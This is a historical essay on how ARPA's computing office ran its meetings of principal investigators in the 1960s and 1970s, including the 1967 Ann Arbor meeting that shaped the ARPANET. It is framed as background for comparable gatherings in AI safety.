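# ARPA's meetings of principal investigators and graduate students, and their counterparts in AI safety

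## ARPA's computing office and its scattered researchers

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was a small office in the Pentagon that paid for a large share of American computing research in the 1960s and 1970s. It belonged to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. IPTO's directors regularly brought together their principal investigators (PIs), the researchers who led the funded projects and answered to the office for them. These gatherings were called PI meetings or contractors' meetings. A contractor was any university, company or institute with an ARPA research contract. The office also ran conferences for the projects' graduate students, without their professors.

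People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, now hold retreats and workshops for established researchers and run fellowships for newcomers. Anyone who wants to learn from ARPA's earlier meetings needs to know what sort of office called them and why its director thought he needed them.

### The office and its directors

The US government set up ARPA in early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Robert Taylor, IPTO's third director, said in *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (McJones, 2008) that the idea was for a quick-reaction agency to pay for long-term research, so that nothing like Sputnik would surprise the country again. ARPA began with space and soon lost most of that work to NASA. It took up computing in June 1961 under the heading of command and control, the military's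 term for how commanders gather information and direct their forces. The Air Force had a large computer that it no longer needed, the Q-32, and a contractor in Santa Monica, the System Development Corporation (SDC), with too little work for its staff. ARPA started a research programme using both, with $5.8 million.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist from the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), took over the programme in October 1962 and shifted its focus to interactive computing, in which a person sits at a keyboard and screen and gets answers at once. At the time, most users left a stack of punched cards with an operator and came back hours or days later for a printout. Computers cost far too much to give each person one, so Licklider backed time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine interactively at the same time. By the beginning of 1964 the programme had its new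 name, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*.

Licklider left for IBM in July 1964, and Ivan Sutherland succeeded him in September, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*. Sutherland was 26, a second lieutenant, and had written Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. Taylor came from NASA as Sutherland's deputy in 1965 and became director in 1966. Larry Roberts, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, then ran the office until 1973. Sources disagree on when Roberts took over from Taylor. SNAC, a catalogue of archival records, lists Taylor as director until 1969, while Norberg (1989), in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*, lists Roberts as director from 1968.

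The directors came from research, served short terms and then returned to research. Licklider later directed Project MAC, the MIT time-sharing project that he had funded. Sutherland and Taylor both spent time at the University of Utah, where Taylor had funded a centre for computer graphics. Taylor thought that nobody should hold the job for long because it carried so much money and leverage. Licklider explained the short terms differently, saying that most of his colleagues would rather spend government money in their own laboratories than work in Washington.

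The office had very few staff. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider described "a very small operation" with no official advisers, and said that he did not want to spend time on hiring. He had a Colonel Cleven to receive the people who came to the Pentagon with something to sell, perhaps one in 30 or 40 of whom had anything worth funding. Under Taylor, the office at one point consisted of the director and his secretary. It could stay that small partly because the armed services' own research offices, such as the Office of Naval Research, acted as its agents and chased up the progress reports.

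The office's budget for computer research was the largest of any federal agency (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). In 1963 Licklider divided it among nine organisations: SDC, the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford, Berkeley, UCLA, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, MIT, and two companies, Information International and Thompson Ramo Wooldridge. Eight did work connected with time-sharing, and four received money for artificial intelligence. By Taylor's time the budget had reached about $19 million, most of which went to campus laboratories around Boston and in California.

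### Approval without a committee

Taylor told McJones that his boss, the director of ARPA, was the only person he had to convince before starting a project. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, a proposal had to pass a committee. Taylor said in an interview with Pelkey (2017) that his boss approved the ARPANET, the network that would link the contractors' computers, after probably 15 minutes of discussion.

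According to Taylor, every earlier IPTO project had begun as an unsolicited proposal from the researchers. Licklider's recollections suggest that the office played a larger part than "unsolicited" implies. He toured laboratories, explained what he needed, and looked for what he called convergence. He set out the themes he wanted in MIT's proposal, his first, and discussed it at length with Robert Fano, who wrote it. In other cases, he told Aspray and Norberg, he "practically wrote the proposal" because the researcher was bright but could not see why a proposal needed milestones. Taylor did something similar at Utah. When David Evans, who was building a computer science department there, came to ask for money, Taylor suggested that they make it a centre for graphics.

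So the director chose the subject, often shaped the proposal and then approved it, with one superior to persuade and no outside reviewers. He had to rely on his knowledge of people. Licklider considered himself "a good picker of people". When he recruited young psychologists in the 1950s, he gave them an analogies test, and his rule of thumb was to hire anyone who scored 85 or better. He could hardly test professors, so at ARPA he went by reputation, visits and conversation. He said that everything he knew came from thinking or from visiting laboratories.

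Licklider openly admitted that he could not judge work beyond the people and subjects he knew. A man once brought him a mathematical technique for engineering that he thought was a very good idea. Licklider could not tell whether it was original or whether any mathematician would have recognised it, so he turned it down and tried to put the man in touch with people who had money for mathematics. Taylor trusted personal knowledge even when he had a formal evaluation. His evaluators ranked another company first for the ARPANET contract, but he chose BBN, the runner-up, because its people resembled those in the laboratories IPTO already funded and in many cases knew them.

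This way of working was fast, and it let the office fund unproven subjects that a cautious committee might have refused. It also made the quality of the programme depend on how well one or two people in Washington knew a few dozen researchers around the country. Regular meetings were an obvious way to keep that knowledge current. This is an inference from how the office worked, though Licklider came close to saying it when he recalled telling the contractors that the programme's future would come largely from their suggestions.

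### A subject in pieces

The researchers needed contact for their own reasons. Computer science barely existed as a discipline in 1962, and few universities had a department for it. Licklider's contractors included electrical engineers, mathematicians and psychologists, and most were in California or Massachusetts. He had also divided the work among them. He described the result to Aspray and Norberg as a network of contracts in which each laboratory took on a few of the pieces, with no guarantee that the pieces would work together. To combine them, he said, he would have to have one place interact with another and "get these guys together frequently".

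Each centre also had its own computer, operating system and favoured programming language, and a program from one was usually of no use at another. Even in 1966 Taylor needed a separate terminal in his Pentagon office for each system he wanted to use. Kita recounts that Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute, who later produced the computer mouse, had earlier asked for a local computer on which to build an interactive workstation. Licklider instead had him connect a display to the Q-32 at SDC, some 300 miles away, where another group was still converting the machine to time-sharing. Engelbart called that first year "very unproductive".

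Licklider's first remedy, shortly after he arrived at ARPA, was to invite other officials who funded computing research to his office to compare notes. Taylor, then at NASA, was one of them. He had admired Licklider's writing for years and was astonished when Licklider greeted him by talking about Taylor's master's thesis on how people locate sounds. Licklider's account, given twenty years before Taylor's, agrees on the main point and adds that for a time the group met about every month and that its members were "fairly factual with each other" about what they had.

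He did not claim that this was entirely good. ARPA's funding gave the superiors of other agencies a reason to refuse those agencies more money for computing, although the agencies also helped ARPA spend some of its own money. The meetings did not produce a formal division of the field, but they led, at least indirectly, to Taylor's later recruitment to IPTO by Licklider and Sutherland. Sutherland did not know Taylor, so Taylor suspected that Licklider's influence had decided the appointment.

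### The memorandum of April 1963

The next meeting was to be for the researchers, and Licklider wrote his best-known memorandum when he had to postpone it. He sent *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider, 1963) on 23 April 1963, and writers on the origins of the internet have often treated it as a prophecy. Its stated subject was "Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting", and it began with an apology. Licklider had called the group to Palo Alto for 3 May, but his office had just received an urgent task, and his colleagues would try for 10 May instead. When Norberg brought up the postponement in 1988, Licklider talked about helping people with their proposals and did not say whether the group met on the new date.

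Licklider admitted that he felt the need for the meeting intuitively and that he was "at a loss for a name" for the whole enterprise. He reasoned that each researcher needed more software and a bigger machine than he could produce alone in reasonable time. Several groups were about to write compilers (programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions), debugging tools and time-sharing systems, and some of this work would overlap. Perhaps the main purpose of the meeting was to find out who depended on whom, and who could gain from work that somebody else was doing anyway. Licklider wanted everyone to see the others' plans while they were still tentative, "all on one blackboard", so that they could see where a shared convention would help and where one laboratory might give way for the benefit of the rest. He did not want rigid rules, but he saw little point, for example,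 in every centre inventing its own symbol for "contents of".

The memorandum then turns to linked computers, in a passage whose meaning is disputed. Licklider imagined a psychologist at a console at SDC who wants to fit curves to data from a listening experiment. He lacks a program for plotting grids, so he searches the other centres, finds one on a disc in Berkeley, and runs it with his own programs, which are written in a different language. Ideally, the system would decide whether to send the data to the program or the program to the data. Licklider expected at least four large computers and six or eight small ones, and thought most of them might work together only rarely. He asked how machines with different languages could even begin to exchange requests, then broke off because he had a plane to catch.

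Taylor told McJones in 2008 that he had read the memorandum as describing a network of principal investigators, "scattered all over the place", rather than a computer network. He granted that Licklider might have meant computers as well, in which case they would have been time-sharing systems. Kita reads it as describing a computer network. She traces the idea to a 1957 manuscript and to Licklider's 1960 paper on "man–computer symbiosis", which pictured "thinking centers" joined by fast communication lines. She takes the psychologist's story, which fills three of the memorandum's eight pages, as his fullest picture of such a centre. History of Computer Communications quotes Licklider as calling the name an "intentionally grandiloquent" way to express an idea that nobody expected to realize soon. In 1988 he said that he had deliberately talked about the network and deliberately done nothing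 to build it, because getting the separate systems to run was hard enough.

Kita's reading fits the text better, since Licklider describes borrowing a program from Berkeley in too much detail to have only people in mind. Taylor's version is also somewhat less reliable because he was still at NASA in April 1963, NASA is not on the distribution list that Kita found, and a memorandum about people leaves him more of the credit for the ARPANET. But he was right that Licklider wrote it to prepare for a meeting, and most of what Licklider proposed to do there required no network. Kita herself concludes that Licklider's vision did not directly set IPTO's later agenda for networking. The memorandum is valuable for the history of the meetings because it was written at the time and shows that, by the spring of 1963, Licklider wanted his contractors to meet in person and compare plans while they could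 still change them.

### What the history rests on

Little of the other evidence is that close to the events. Most of it comes from interviews given at least a quarter of a century later. Pelkey interviewed Licklider in June 1988 (*Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider*, 2016), and the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing, interviewed him that October, Taylor in February 1989 and Roberts in April 1989. McJones interviewed Taylor in 2008, more than forty years after Taylor became director. There are also memoirs, usually by friends. Fano, whose project at MIT Licklider had funded, wrote the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him, *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (1998).

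The witnesses were frank about their memories. Licklider lost track of whether one episode belonged to his first or his second spell at ARPA (he returned as director in 1974). Taylor put the start of NASA two or three years late, which the published transcript corrects. He also used the interview to dispute the credit that Roberts and another ARPANET engineer, Robert Kahn, had claimed. His audience was friendly, since both the interviewer and the cameraman had worked for him, according to the Computer History Museum's *Taylor, Bob (Robert W.) oral history*. McJones (2009), in *Oral history of Robert W. Taylor*, adds that the transcript has been edited. The recollections are still useful. They deserve the most trust where two people with different interests agree, as Licklider and Taylor do about the gathering of government funders, and the least where a witness is explaining his own importance.

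Licklider's papers are at MIT, and Taylor's went to Stanford in 2017, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Robert W. Taylor Papers M2281*. The two standard histories are *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), by Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, and Mitchell Waldrop's biography of Licklider, *The Dream Machine* (2001). Norberg conducted several of the Babbage Institute interviews himself, so where his book and the interviews agree, they may well be a single source. Later accounts contain errors even on simple points that a document can settle. Kita gives 25 April 1963 as the date of the Palo Alto meeting, and the online chronology entry *Licklider Describes the "Intergalactic Computer Network"* gives the same day as the date of the memorandum. Licklider dated the memorandum 23 April and wrote it about a meeting in May.

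## How the meetings of principal investigators worked

Each year, the director of IPTO called a PI meeting, which the heads of the projects he was funding attended. Taylor told Pelkey in 1988 that Licklider had begun these meetings and that he himself had added a separate one for graduate students (Computer History Museum, *Interview of Robert William “Bob” Taylor*, 2010). Taylor's contractors met in Michigan in 1967, and the PI meetings continued under Roberts and then under Licklider in his second term.

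Papers that participants kept help date the later meetings. Those catalogued as ARPA (1971) come from a meeting in San Diego in February 1971. ARPA (1973) contains the proceedings of a meeting there on 8–10 January 1973, and ARPA (1974) those of one in Los Angeles on 6–8 February 1974. The investigators met in San Diego again on 12–14 March 1975. So by the 1970s the office was holding a three-day meeting each winter, usually in southern California. There is much less evidence for the 1960s, and most of it is recollection.

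The group of principal investigators grew. Licklider divided his 1963 money among nine organisations, whose leading researchers could have sat around one large table. The list of attendees in ARPA (1971) takes up two pages, so by then the group was probably too large for that.

Each project wrote up its year before the meeting. A four-page summary of Stanford's artificial intelligence work in 1970 is labeled "Notebook Insert" (listed in the archive under Feigenbaum, 1971, in *ARPA Contractors Meeting*). The office evidently gave participants a binder to which every project contributed a few pages. A project summary for 1973, in *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1974), follows the same yearly pattern. Because participants had the binder, they didn't have to spend the meeting listing what each laboratory had done.

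### Argument in place of review

The format of the discussions is harder to establish. The best clue is Waldrop's account of the meetings Taylor later ran at Xerox PARC, which the blog post *Two realities II, part 3 of 8* (2018) reproduces. Taylor went to PARC, the copier company's new research centre in Palo Alto, in 1970 to build a computer research group. Waldrop writes that at ARPA, Taylor had used the PI meetings and student conferences to keep a common purpose among groups scattered across a continent. At PARC he did "the same thing, but more frequently". Each week one member of the group presented his work for about an hour, after which his colleagues "would have at him". Taylor made only these meetings compulsory. The group called them Dealer Meetings because each speaker set the rules for his own session, as a card dealer calls the game.

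If the PI meetings of the late 1960s had the same format as PARC's, an investigator gave a long talk about his own project and then faced hard questions from people who ran similar ones. But Waldrop's details are about PARC, where everyone had the same employer and could continue an argument after the meeting. The investigators worked for different institutions, met once a year and drew on the same funds, so they may well have been more polite.

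To keep such arguments useful, Taylor distinguished two kinds of disagreement, which he explained to a columnist who quoted him in the Los Angeles Times' *How Bob Taylor assembled the team that invented personal computing* (2017). In a Class One disagreement, neither person can state the other's view in a way that the other accepts. In a Class Two disagreement, both can. Taylor thought that Class One disagreements were destructive and that people could work through Class Two ones together, so he tried to turn the first kind into the second by asking each person to describe the other's view fairly, without having to give in. One member of the PARC group said that the exercise brought out unspoken assumptions and facts that one person knew and another did not, so that by the end "you all know the same set of things".

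According to some accounts, Taylor even provoked arguments at the PI meetings to judge the people and their projects. This is plausible and consistent with his having no review committee, but the testimony about PARC does not confirm that he did so at ARPA.

By watching investigators question each other, a funder can learn things that a written report might omit, since its writer chooses which facts to include. A questioner who has tried to build the same thing knows where the difficulties are and can ask about them, and the speaker has to answer on the spot. The funder also learns about the questioner, who may understand the problem better than the person being paid to solve it. Licklider once turned down a mathematical technique because he could not tell whether it was original. A director who put such an idea in front of a dozen investigators could watch whether the others took it seriously,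 whether the speaker understood their objections, and whether anyone changed his mind, so he did not need to settle the question himself.

The method's obvious weakness is that it rewards people who argue well and have friends in the room. Taylor told McJones a story that illustrates this. George Pake, the head of PARC, wanted the new laboratory to use the Sigma 7, a computer from a company that Xerox had just bought, but Taylor's group wanted a competitor's machine, the PDP-10. Taylor proposed that Pake invite the Sigma 7's designers and listen while the two sides talked. His engineers, he said, "tore them up one side and down the other", and Pake gave way. (The group ended up building its own copy of the PDP-10.) The debate showed Pake, more convincingly than a memorandum could have, that Taylor's people knew more about the Sigma 7 than its designers did. But Taylor also said that there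 was "no way" the visitors could have won. He arranged the debate because he already knew how it would go, and a director who chooses the topic and the participants can do the same at a PI meeting.

### One trip or 210

The meetings also saved a great deal of travel. If 15 investigators each visit the other 14 sites to see what the others are doing, they make 15 × 14 = 210 trips. If one visit is enough for host and visitor to learn about each other, they need 105. A meeting takes 15 trips, or 14 if one of the investigators is the host. The difference widens as the group grows, because the number of visits rises roughly with the square of the number of sites. With 30 investigators, visiting every other site takes 870 trips, while a meeting takes 30.

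At a meeting, somebody in Pittsburgh with a problem could find out directly that somebody in Santa Monica had solved it. Licklider and Taylor also visited their contractors, but if the director had relied on touring all 15 sites to pass on news, he alone would have had to notice such matches. The investigators at a meeting also heard the same thing at the same time, and each knew that the others had heard it. This matters when a group wants to agree on a convention, as Licklider had hoped in 1963, because nobody wants to adopt one that the other laboratories may never have heard of.

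Time at the meeting is scarce. Three days have 24 working hours, so if each of 15 investigators talks for an hour, nine hours remain for argument, or 36 minutes per speaker. Thirty hour-long talks would not fit. A larger group has to shorten the talks, split up or put more on paper, and the notebook was probably partly a response to the shortage of time.

A funder can still learn things from a visit that he can't learn from a meeting. He sees whether the machine works, can talk to the programmers and students who use it, and hears objections that people might not make in public. During most of 1966 Taylor went from contractor to contractor describing the computer network he was planning, and met what he called "a wide variety of reactions". Some investigators asked whether they would have to give up computing time to people outside their own community. This was a reasonable worry for somebody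 with an overloaded machine, though Taylor thought it provincial. The worry must have been easier to admit to one visitor than to a roomful of colleagues who would have liked to use that machine.

Visits also help a funder judge what a laboratory can take on. When Taylor helped to choose the network's first sites, he weighed how many staff programmers each place had and how busy they were. An investigator has some reason to exaggerate when asked about this in front of his peers and his funder, so a visit to his laboratory would be a better guide. Taylor made private visits first, and all the contractors then held a discussion in Michigan.

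### San Diego, March 1975

The meeting of March 1975 is unusually well documented because the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory kept its correspondence on its computer and many of the files survive. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", prepared the laboratory's paper for the meeting. The file is dated 23 February, more than two weeks before the meeting opened.

McCarthy's *1974 ARPA Project Summary* (1975) covered the year's work under six headings. The first was formal reasoning, his own subject, in which the laboratory had used a proof-checking program to express the rules of the programming language Pascal in logic. Other groups had written programs that write short programs, such as one for sorting three items, and had made two robot arms cooperate on assembly tasks that one arm could not manage. A vision program could recognise objects about as complicated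 as a doll or a hammer. Under "Training", McCarthy reported that six staff members had published doctoral dissertations and that another 32 graduate students had received direct support.

The summary is clear and brief, and nearly everything in it is a success. McCarthy conceded that one system's understanding of programs was "rudimentary" and that the rules for another were incomplete, but he mentioned no abandoned projects, no costs and hardly any plans. One would expect this of a page that both funder and rivals would read. It also shows why a director would want to hear questions, since he could learn from the notebook what a laboratory had finished but not what it had tried and given up.

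Other contractors followed the same pattern. Amarel and Srinivasan (1975) wrote a summary headed *ARPA Contractors Meeting* for Rutgers University, as did Bryan (1975) for the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Abbott (1975) for the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. The Stanford Research Institute sent at least three such summaries. Watson (1975) and Norton (1975) each wrote one for its Augmentation Research Center, and Magill (1975) wrote one about sending digitised speech over the ARPANET. Each summary was three or four pages long. The office apparently wanted a report from each project, even when one institution had several.

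Participants also wrote forward-looking position papers. McCarthy's files contain one from BBN, the firm that had built the ARPANET's switching computers. That paper, *Control and Monitoring Systems Using Packet Technology* (Heart and Sher, 1975), proposed a new use for the network's basic technique, in which many users share a line by sending their data in small addressed blocks called packets. An aeroplane contains miles of wire connecting each control and instrument to its own sensor or motor. The wire itself is cheap, but installing it, repairing it and carrying its weight are expensive. Heart and Sher suggested fitting every device with a small standard module and running one shared line past all of them. A sensor would put an addressed packet on the line, and the right instrument would pick it up. A pilot's instrument could then plug into any socket in the cockpit.

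They had not built any of this. They asked what the modules would cost, which uses could afford them first, whether a few standard types would be enough, and where civilians might use them. They called their answers speculation. A module made in 1975 would need 10 to 30 chips and cost about $1,000. They thought one or two chips at $10 was "not unreasonable" in five to ten years. They expected aircraft and spacecraft to use the modules first, and thought traffic control, large buildings and cars might follow. They recommended a study of the costs, the benefits and the main technical obstacles.

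Heart and Sher's position paper is much closer than McCarthy's summary to what Licklider wanted in 1963, when he asked his contractors to compare tentative plans. Heart and Sher let potential critics and competitors see an idea before they had any results to protect. The paper was also an early pitch to the office that might pay for the study, and they took care to begin with aircraft and spacecraft. One position paper is not enough to show how common the practice was.

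The third kind of preparation was a questionnaire. Licklider and a colleague had asked eight people, including McCarthy and the former IPTO director Ivan Sutherland, to recommend how the office should buy computing for its contractors. On 20 February the group's leader, Weiner, sent every investigator *Request for Information* (Weiner, 1975), which asked what machines they used, who paid for them, whether they had enough, and how much more they would need over the next five to ten years. He also asked for examples of how the ARPANET had helped people to collaborate, "other than simply the delivery of computing power". Replies were due by 10 March, two days before the meeting, presumably so that the group could use them there.

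The group kept working after the meeting. It had a draft report by 12 May, and its members were still arguing over it in July. Markowitz (1975) wanted the office to start looking immediately for a replacement for TENEX, an operating system that BBN had written under an ARPA contract, and to pay only for absolutely necessary changes to it in the meantime. He admitted that this was a strong position, but complained that his earlier and "more reasoned comments" had had no impact. By 1975, a PI meeting was part of a longer exchange in which the contractors helped to write the office's policy. This gave the office expert advice at little cost, but it also meant that people with a stake in the answer, including McCarthy, advised on how to share out computers among themselves and their competitors.

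At the San Diego meeting, Licklider told the investigators that ARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, wanted research with a military customer ready to take it over. He also described Heilmeier's interest in "silver bullets", such as better sonar. On Easter Sunday, just over two weeks later, Licklider began a long message to six people at five AI laboratories. He told them that the trouble he had talked about at the meeting was "deeper than I then realized". ARPA had spent more than $50 million on artificial intelligence in over ten years, and when Heilmeier asked what national defence had gained from it, most people said that they did not know, or even "nothing".

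Licklider apologised for writing. He would much rather have talked to each recipient, face to face or by telephone, so that he could react to their answers immediately, and he called the written word "no proper medium for this kind of communication". He then asked for their "counsel and help" and proposed a plan to add engineers and military users to the community. He also planned to bring the AI investigators to Washington to meet Heilmeier. Licklider could learn from a notebook what the laboratories had done, but he needed conversation to find out how far they would compromise, and they needed it to find out how worried he was.

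### Candour in front of the funder

The investigators held all these discussions in front of the man who set their budgets, and the directors knew that this control over money gave them leverage. Taylor told McJones that SDC had cooperated in an early networking experiment "because I was funding that work". When Roberts repeatedly refused to leave Lincoln Laboratory for Washington, Taylor had ARPA's director remind the laboratory's head that ARPA paid for about half of it, and Roberts soon accepted. An investigator therefore had reason to be careful. If he admitted a failure, he might lose his next contract, and if he described a good idea too early, a rival might get the money for it.

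McCarthy's correspondence from August 1975 shows how a funding decision looked to a contractor. In an unsigned reply of 25 August, apparently from IPTO, the writer told him that he had requested considerably more money in his new proposal than the office had, and that one section was still too vague. The writer added that ARPA headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, the first subject in his San Diego summary, because understanding mathematical proofs had little to do with "tangible Defense problems". The writer liked the new direction of the work on vision. Two days later Russell (1975) wrote for the office that any final action had to wait for a budget review with the director on 3 September.

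The main objections were about cost and military relevance, not the quality of McCarthy's work on proofs, which the computer scientists at the meeting could have argued about. This may have made the meetings freer, since an investigator could lose a technical argument in San Diego without losing his contract. But it also gave everyone a reason to talk up the military uses of their work in front of the director. Licklider had warned them in April that his office would be "pressing on you in ways not natural to my philosophy", although he added that he did not want to push them into research they did not want to do.

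There is fair evidence that contractors spoke their minds to the office, at least about some things. Several told Taylor they disliked his network. Roberts said no to him for months. Markowitz attacked a report the office had asked for. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie, recalled that he, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky of MIT had always been "very cooperative and very competitive". He was talking about the 1950s, before IPTO existed, so the office did not create their rivalry. A participant quoted by Telepolis, apparently Licklider, remembered "some competition and some cooperation" in the community the office funded.

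Most of these examples come from private conversations and messages, however, and in none of them does an investigator admit to the whole group that his project had failed. The witnesses are also a favourable sample, because Newell and McCarthy had ARPA's support for many years. People who lost their funding early, or never got it, would have had less reason to remember the meetings kindly.

The investigators were probably frank with each other about technical questions, but much less so about whether a whole line of work deserved its money. On that question they and Licklider had a common interest, since he needed their successes to defend his budget and they relied on him to defend it. He came close to admitting this problem in his Easter message, where he wrote that basic science could not get along "playing so much to itself", as it was "allegedly and probably actually" doing. He wanted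 military laboratories and industrial contractors to join the community, partly because the researchers would learn things from tests in real use that they were not telling each other.

Money probably also affected how freely they talked. IPTO's budget had more than tripled by Taylor's time, and while the programme was growing, one laboratory could succeed without taking money from another. By April 1975 Licklider expected a "level or declining budget" for some time. The AI laboratories were to receive the same total as the year before, but that money now had to cover military applications as well, leaving less for the basic research that most of them did.

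## How a meeting helped to launch the ARPANET

The ARPANET is a rare case of a plan that can be traced through a PI meeting. Taylor and Wesley Clark, a computer designer at Washington University in St. Louis, both described the meeting to an interviewer in 1988, and Taylor described it again in 2008. A surviving letter from November 1967 provides a check on their memories.

Taylor took the plan to Charles Herzfeld, the director of ARPA, in February 1966, and Herzfeld gave him about a million dollars from another programme. In his 1988 interview for the Computer History Museum, Taylor said he had argued that the office would have to learn how to make different kinds of computers communicate, and that experts on the same subject in California and Massachusetts could work together. He had also argued that a network might keep working when parts of it failed, which would interest the Defense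 Department. In 2008 he told McJones that his main motive had been social. People who used the same time-sharing system discovered each other's programs, data and interests through it, and he wanted this to happen between laboratories too.

IPTO also had a financial motive, according to *Observations on the Beginnings of the Internet* (Walden, 2002). Walden, who programmed the network's first switching computers, said that IPTO was supporting a couple of dozen institutions and hoped it might no longer have to buy each of them a new mainframe. If the office bought fewer computers, people without one would have to use somebody else's, so the investigators who had worried about giving up computing time to outsiders had understood the plan correctly.

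Some investigators who liked the network had trouble interesting their own staff in it. In History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET*, Licklider recalled that Roberts needed 10 or 15 percent of everybody's effort to get the network going. Licklider "loved the network", and as head of Project MAC he told his people to expect to spend at least 10 percent of their effort on it, but most of them were much more interested in what they were already doing.

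### The meeting in Ann Arbor

The 1967 PI meeting was at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Taylor had previously raised the network only in private. He now told the whole group that ARPA was going to build it, and what remained for them to discuss was how. Clark told Pelkey, in *Interview of Wesley (Wes) Clark* (2010), that he could remember hardly any other subject from the meeting, and that Taylor and Roberts ran the session together.

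Accounts differ on what Roberts proposed. Taylor said Roberts was thinking of one large computer in the middle of the country that would control the whole network, perhaps at the Strategic Air Command's base in Omaha, Nebraska. Clark remembered the investigators trying to work out how each large machine could talk directly to all the others. History of Computer Communications, an online history that draws on Pelkey's interviews, describes a choice between a central switch and a network that passed messages from site to site. Roberts probably had no fixed design. Taylor said Roberts was not "irrevocably wedded" to the central computer, and the meeting was a chance to hear objections before choosing.

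The investigators had different computers and no common language for connecting them. If 15 sites each wrote a separate program for communicating with each of the other 14, they would need 210 programs. Clark pointed out that there were fewer types of machine than machines. With five types, 20 programs would cover every pair of different types, but somebody would still have to write them and revise them whenever a machine changed. A common language would reduce the work to one program per site. According to Clark, each investigator was pushing his own approach to that language, and whoever won the argument would have saved himself a lot of trouble.

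None of the witnesses named anyone who volunteered for a task at the meeting. Roberts asked Frank Westervelt of the University of Michigan for a position paper on how the computers should exchange messages, check for errors and identify users, but History of Computer Communications places that request before the meeting. Taylor remembered that Leonard Kleinrock at UCLA wanted to measure the network's performance as part of his research, and that Engelbart wanted to develop an information service for it. Taylor did not say when either man offered.

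### Clark's small computers

Clark was well placed to see past the quarrel because he had no large computer in St. Louis to share, and so no computing time to lose and no language to promote. He had also long been sceptical of time-sharing. When an MIT committee wrote the report that led to Project MAC, only Clark and the committee's chairman refused to sign it. He preferred small machines that one person could use alone, and he had designed one, the LINC, for laboratories.

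Towards the end of the meeting, Clark passed Taylor a note that read "I see what to do". Taylor said in 2008 that he asked Clark about it while driving a group of them to the airport. Clark suggested putting a small computer at every site, connecting the small computers to each other, and connecting each large machine only to the small one beside it. Taylor thought this was brilliant and asked Evans, the investigator from Utah, who said it sounded right. When Roberts or Taylor asked who could build the small computers, Clark named his oldest friend, Frank Heart, whose firm BBN later won the contract.

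The small computers became known as interface message processors, or IMPs. Clark described his idea as taking the large machines "outside the network". ARPA could have one contractor build and program all the IMPs to the same design. Each site then had to write a program for only one connection, so 15 sites would need 15 programs instead of 210. ARPA would also set the rules for that connection, so the investigators no longer had to agree on whose rules to adopt before work could start. They still had to agree on how their large machines would communicate through the IMPs. ARPA left this to graduate students and young engineers from the sites, who formed the Network Working Group.

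Both designs would have given each site just one connection, but Clark's was better than the central computer in Omaha because of how it carried traffic. In a centralised network, every message has to go through the centre, so even one from UCLA to SDC, a few miles away in Santa Monica, would have travelled to Nebraska and back. If the central machine stops, the whole network stops. Roberts and his assistant Barry Wessler later wrote that a central switch copes with large blocks of data but "saturates very quickly" when messages are small, and people typing at terminals send many small messages. In Clark's design, each IMP has lines to a few others, and they pass a message along until it arrives. If a line or an IMP fails, the rest can send messages another way. Taylor had disliked the central computer mostly because he distrusted centralised control of anything, but he had found no alternative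 to suggest.

The design largely satisfied investigators who objected to the extra work, but did very little for those who objected to sharing their computers. If the large machines had run the network themselves, each would have spent some of its time storing, checking and forwarding messages unrelated to its own users. The IMPs took over that work, though each site still had to find a programmer to connect its computer. The IMPs did nothing to stop outsiders from running programs on a contractor's machine, and they made the machine much easier to reach.

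A letter from Kleinrock to Roberts shows that the conversation in the car fixed only the outline of the ARPANET's architecture, although Taylor told McJones that it fixed the architecture itself. The letter, dated 3 November 1967, summarises a working session held three days earlier at RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica (Kleinrock, 1967). Five people attended, one of whom left after an hour. Kleinrock and his colleagues thought that there were still "so many unknowns and unsolved issues" about the IMP that nobody could write a proper specification. They wanted four people, from MIT, UCLA, the Stanford Research Institute and Michigan, to define it before ARPA looked for a builder, which would take less than two-thirds of a person's working year. Kleinrock and Glen Culler of Santa Barbara had agreed to simulate the network on Culler's computer. The letter is the clearest early evidence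 of who took on which task.

The group also recommended buying three IMPs first and placing them near each other, so that faults would be cheap to find and fix. In 1988 Taylor remembered wanting the first four sites fairly close together but could no longer recall why. Three of them were in California and the fourth was in Utah, probably for the reason given in the letter.

### Conflicts in the testimony

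The witnesses disagree about who was in the car and whether it was a cab or a rented car. In June 1988 Taylor listed Clark, Roberts, himself and possibly Licklider. A month later Clark remembered sharing a cab with Evans, Al Blue (IPTO's administrator), and Taylor or Roberts or both. By 2008 Taylor was sure he had driven Evans, Clark, Blue and Roberts in a rented car.

Taylor's later list agrees with Clark's but not with Taylor's own earlier one. Taylor may have remembered more by then, but he and Clark were close friends and had had twenty years to compare stories. Clark's list was not entirely independent either, because Pelkey had already mentioned some names to him. History of Computer Communications quotes Taylor as saying "taxi ride" and "cab", but in the interview transcript he says "ride" and "car". It also says that he visited the contractors after Roberts joined, but Taylor said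 he visited them while he was still trying to recruit Roberts.

None of this affects the main point, since Clark and Taylor agree that Clark passed a note at the meeting and explained his idea on the way to the airport. They differ slightly on how the idea came about. Taylor said he had discussed the central computer with Clark beforehand and got him to think about the problem. Clark did not remember this and said he saw the answer during the meeting. He also thought the answer was "fairly obvious" and that somebody else would soon have found it.

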